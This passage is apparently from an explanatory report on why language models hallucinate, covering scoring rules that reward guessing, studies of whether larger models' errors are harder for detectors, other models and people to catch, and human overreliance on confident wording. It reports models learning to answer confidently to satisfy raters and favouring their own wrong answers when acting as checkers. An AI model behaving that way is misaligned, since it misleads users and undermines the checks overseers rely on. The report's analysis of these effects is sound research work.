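*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, argues instead that models give false answers because their training and tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

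They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain amount confident, *t*, and taking away *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 50% sure would lose four points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, it would gain half a point on average.

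Training can reward guessing more directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a common way of training models on mathematics problems rewards only a matching number, so a model never gains anything by declining to answer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate models' answers often prefer confident ones, and models learn to satisfy that preference. Both are consistent with the greater confidence of instruction-tuned models, as is a result for GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions matched how often they were right, but afterwards they matched less well.

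But rewards for guessing can't be the whole explanation. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on random sequences made overshadowing errors without being rewarded for answering. Kalai and colleagues themselves argue that base models will get some arbitrary facts wrong even before further training. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

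Associations help determine which wrong answer a model gives, while rewards help determine whether it gives one instead of abstaining. When a model gets Obama's birthplace wrong, an association leads it to answer "Chicago" rather than "Portland". If its training had rewarded admitting uncertainty, it might have said that it wasn't sure.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers with little loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But the refusal experiment by Cheang and colleagues suggests that this kind of training removes unassociated errors much more easily than associated ones.

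By a rough calculation, if Llama 3 refused questions at the rates it learned from unassociated errors, its unassociated errors would fall from 7,381 to about 1,330 and its associated errors from 1,406 to about 1,010. The associated share of errors would rise from 16% to 43%. The model would also lose almost 30% of its correct answers. Companies' newest models tend to differ from older ones in this kind of training as well as in size, so the training alone could give a newer model a larger share of plausible errors.

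## Are larger models' errors harder to detect?

Errors by more capable models seem to be harder for other language models to catch. It is unknown whether people also find them harder to spot, because the best-known experiment with human checkers reported its results by question difficulty, not model size. The best-known experiment with trained detectors did compare model sizes, but its measure falls as errors become rarer, even if they are no harder to recognise.

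### Models trained on known facts

When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, it is usually impossible to tell whether the fact was missing from its training data or the model failed to learn it. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a database of facts. Each fact had three parts, such as a person, the relation "date of birth" and the date. They gave a model the first two parts and counted its answer as a hallucination if it matched nothing in the training data for that pair.

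The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters. Among models trained on the same facts, larger ones that trained for longer made fewer errors. On a set of about 6.5 million facts, the best models still made errors on about 5% of the facts in their training data, or about 1.5% if they always chose the most likely next token. Reaching 5% took a model roughly ten times larger than the usual formulas recommend for that amount of data. On facts that weren't in the training data, every model was wrong at least half the time.

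Because errors were so hard to eliminate, Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise them. They started each detector as a copy of the model it would judge, then trained it on examples of that model's right and wrong answers. The detectors' accuracy rose with model size, but this means little, because a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate if only 5% of answers are wrong.

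The researchers therefore relied on two other quantities:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong.
- **Recall** is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags.

A detector gives each answer a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of errors flagged, but usually lowers precision, the share of flagged answers that are errors, because more correct answers are flagged too. The area under the curve of precision against recall at every threshold (AUC-PR) is 1 for a perfect detector. Hron and colleagues found that this area was smaller for larger models and concluded that hallucinations are harder to detect in more powerful models.

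### Rare errors and difficult errors

AUC-PR depends on the proportion of hallucinations because precision does, contrary to what Hron and colleagues write. Suppose a detector judges 1,000 answers from each of two models, catching 80% of errors and wrongly flagging 10% of correct answers.

| | Half the answers are wrong | 5% of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 400 | 40 |
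| Correct answers flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers missed | 100 | 10 |

The detector is equally good at recognising errors in both columns, yet its precision falls from 89% to 30%. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *T* the share of errors the detector catches and *F* the share of correct answers it flags, then:

Precision = *eT* ÷ (*eT* + (1 − *e*)*F*)

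To keep its precision at 89% in the right-hand column, the detector would have to flag no more than 5 of the 950 correct answers, or about 0.5% instead of 10%.

AUC-PR has the same problem. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC-PR roughly equal to the share of answers that are wrong, which would be 0.5 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. The largest models in the experiment made the fewest errors, so their detectors would probably have scored lower even if every model's errors had been equally easy to detect.

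This criticism assumes that the researchers measured precision and recall for hallucinations, not for correct answers. They never state this explicitly, but they describe AUC-PR as a measure of how well detectors identify hallucinations, and the scores fell as hallucinations became rarer. If they had measured precision and recall for correct answers, random guessing would have scored about 0.95 for the largest models, and a falling score would have been strong evidence that larger models' errors were harder to detect.

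Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the differing error rates strongly affected their detectors and that they made no real attempt to adjust for this. A detector for a large model also had fewer errors to learn from, which could make it worse even if the errors were no subtler.

A better test would set each detector's threshold so that it flags, say, 10% of correct answers, and then compare the share of errors each one catches. Researchers could also use the score from Cheang and colleagues, which is based on how often a detector ranks an error as more suspicious than a correct answer. Neither measure depends directly on how common errors are. Training every detector on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would also help. Larger models' errors might still be harder to detect, but AUC-PR alone can't establish that.

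Low precision matters to users because they may start ignoring alarms if seven in ten are false, as in the right-hand column. But users in that column also face only 10 undetected errors per 1,000 answers instead of 100.

### Errors checked by another model

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that mostly avoids this problem. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions and judged answers from all 15 models. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions and 901 problems in logic and scientific reasoning.

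Each model answered each question 64 times, and the researchers picked eight of those answers for checking, four right and four wrong where possible. The checking model saw the question and the proposed answer but not the answer key. It wrote out its reasoning, then accepted or rejected the answer. The researchers reported the share of wrong answers rejected separately from the share of right answers accepted, so that a model's errors wouldn't look hard to catch just because it made few of them.

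As the models producing the answers became more capable, the checkers rejected a substantially smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of their right ones. The checkers' ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with question difficulty, so the drop in rejections probably isn't mainly due to strong models failing on hard questions, where mistakes are difficult to see.

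When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions shrank by about three quarters. The smaller model had more errors to remove, and they were presumably easier to recognise.

This is the best evidence that more capable models' errors are harder to detect. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues ranked models by how many questions they answered correctly, which is related to size but not the same. They also didn't separate plausible errors from unrelated ones, so the stronger models' errors may have been harder to detect on average only because fewer of them were blatant. Cheang and colleagues found associated errors much harder to detect than others, but nobody seems to have tested whether plausible errors alone get harder to detect across several sizes of one model family.

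### A detector that worked about equally well

Another experiment found no such trend. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that turns the facts in a model's answer into questions for the model to answer. Suppose a model has written that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. If it is then asked which years Argentina won and answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, the detector would flag 2006 as inconsistent. The detector also checks how confident the model is in its new answer.

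The researchers tried this on three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3, using three sets of factual questions. They stated that hallucinations were the target and published the error rates, so readers can compare each AUC-PR with the score for random guessing.

| | 3.8 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open: AUC-PR | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| NQ Open: score for guessing | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
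| HotpotQA: AUC-PR | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA: score for guessing | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| WebQA: AUC-PR | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| WebQA: score for guessing | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The detector's performance looks slightly better for the larger models, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as similar across sizes. Its margin over guessing grew from 0.04 for the smallest model to 0.17 for the largest on NQ Open, and from 0.05 to 0.12 on HotpotQA. On WebQA it hardly changed.

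However, the detector uses a language model to answer its questions. If each Phi-3 model checked its own answers, the larger ones were probably better checkers, which could have hidden an increase in how hard their errors were to detect. The largest Phi-3 model is also less than four times the size of the smallest, while the largest open model in the experiment by Zhou, Xu and colleagues was 36 times the size of the smallest.

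### Do larger detectors work better?

If stronger models make subtler errors, a stronger detector might compensate. Hron and colleagues report that larger detectors did better on the same model's answers. But they trained the "larger" detectors by retraining all of the model's parameters, and the "smaller" ones by retraining only the final layer. That shows the benefit of more extensive retraining, which isn't quite the same as the benefit of a bigger model.

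Other experiments have found little or no benefit from size. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) trained detectors to identify errors in a finished text from the internal activity of a small model processing it. They tried seven models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, and the scores differed by only 2.3 percentage points. On one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama beat an 8-billion-parameter one. In *MedHallu* (2025), a test of medical hallucinations, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also beat the 7-billion-parameter version.

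*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports more favourable results for large detectors. It tested six models on real conversations, and the larger ones tended to do better, although Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters was mediocre. Even the model that caught the most hallucinations missed nearly 30% of them.

Mathematics shows the same uneven pattern. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, and 29 models then tried to do the same.

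The paper reports two kinds of average of each model's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect steps. This table separates the two accuracies using these averages and the assumption that every model did better on correct steps. That assumption seems safe, since Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

| Checking model | Wrong steps caught | Right steps wrongly flagged |
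|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 33% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 15% | 3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 38% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 37% | 6% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 36% | 8% |
| gpt-oss, smaller version | 57% | 7% |
| gpt-oss, larger version | 62% | 5% |

Quadrupling the size of Qwen3 made no difference, and the largest Qwen2.5 caught fewer than half as many errors as the mid-sized one, though it also raised fewer false alarms. The larger gpt-oss did slightly better than the smaller one. Models differ much more between families than within them, so training seems to matter more than size. By the same calculation, GPT-5 caught about 79% of the wrong steps.

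### Can models recognise their own errors?

An older result suggests that better models are better at recognising their own mistakes. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through intermediate steps, such as whether 10,733 is prime. GPT-4 said it was not, claiming that it equals 3 × 3,577. When asked in a new session whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, it correctly answered no.

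GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims in this way, compared with 67% for ChatGPT. It also answered more questions wrongly, 83% compared with ChatGPT's 60%. These rates imply that GPT-4 still left fewer errors unrecognised, roughly 160 compared with ChatGPT's 290.

This result is weak evidence for two reasons. Every claim the models had to check was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The errors were also unusually easy to check, because the models had made them by answering "yes" or "no" before working through the question. When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, errors on the senator questions disappeared and those on prime numbers fell to 10% or less. An error that comes from a strong association, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, may well reappear when the model checks it.

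Models are also more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, then had each model judge wrong answers from all six with the source hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. If a model would accept 20% of similar errors from other models, these ratios imply it would accept about 37% to 68% of its own.

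A different model is therefore usually a better checker. Asking the same model repeatedly can also miss errors. Chakrabarti found that repeated answers agreed more often on false claims when those claims followed other false claims.

### Can people spot the errors?

The most influential study of people checking models' answers is Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). It covered ten GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and 12 BLOOM models, released between 2020 and 2023. The smallest had 350 million parameters and the largest with a published size had 176 billion.

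The researchers tested the models on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They worded each question in 15 ways and classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

Later and larger models gave more correct answers, but many also gave more incorrect ones because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Zhou and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models to separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning. Instruction tuning greatly reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. Wrong answers also became considerably more common with scale among base models.

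Much of the early models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than a sign that they knew their limits. Some of the change in later models was therefore from nonsense to wrong answers that looked sensible, which in this report's terms is a shift away from unrelated errors and not a loss of caution. The instruction-tuned models avoided questions less often overall, but when they did, they were more likely to say that they didn't know.

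The models also made errors on questions that people consider easy. No LLaMA model got as many as 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the five areas, after allowing for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Users therefore couldn't safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

In a separate experiment, people recruited online judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers as correct. This error was rare enough to be reasonably safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers 10% to 40% of the time.

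People recognised that some questions were hard but didn't reject more of the answers to them, even though the models got more of them wrong. This shows that human checking was unreliable, but it doesn't show that larger models' errors were harder to spot, because the published curves compare easy and hard questions rather than different models. Most participants weren't experts, so a chemist checking chemistry answers might do much better.

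No one seems to have fully replicated the finding with newer models. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) restates the finding more narrowly, attributing the fall in avoidance and the rise in plausible wrong answers to models adapted to follow instructions, in the settings that the study tested.

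That narrower version has held up better. The original study left out models that use tools or long reasoning, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a capable recent model, often abstained on Artificial Analysis' test.

How easily people detect an error may depend more on the kind of error than on which model made it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people and models chains of reasoning that contained a contradiction, an invented claim or a missing step. Both found the missing step hardest to notice, probably because nothing on the page arouses suspicion. A plausible error likewise arouses less suspicion than nonsense does.

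### Relying on answers without checking

People often use an answer's wording to decide whether to check it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. The researchers separately measured how often three models' confidently worded answers were wrong on a large multiple-choice test.

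| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o wrong when confident | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, wrong when confident | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, wrong when confident | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Multiplying the first row by one of the others estimates how often someone would rely on a confident wrong answer. In English, this gives 7% for GPT-4o, 24% for the larger Llama and 25% for the smaller one. In Japanese, it gives 12%, 42% and 55%. The risk is lower for the more accurate models simply because they make fewer errors.

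The experiment can't show whether better models' errors are more convincing, because participants never saw the answers and Rathi and colleagues applied the same rate of reliance to all three models. Their results suggest that a model's wording is a poor guide to its accuracy. The two Llama models were about as accurate when they sounded unsure as when they sounded certain, and GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. Models also rarely express their confidence in words unless asked, and earlier research found that people rely on plain statements even more than on confident ones.

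People may also check less as models improve. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that if AI is right often enough, people might stop fact-checking. Suppose users check half the answers of a model that is wrong 20% of the time, and always notice an error when they check. They miss 10 errors in every 100 answers. If a better model is wrong 10% of the time but users check a tenth of its answers, they miss nine, almost as many as before, even though its errors are no harder to recognise.
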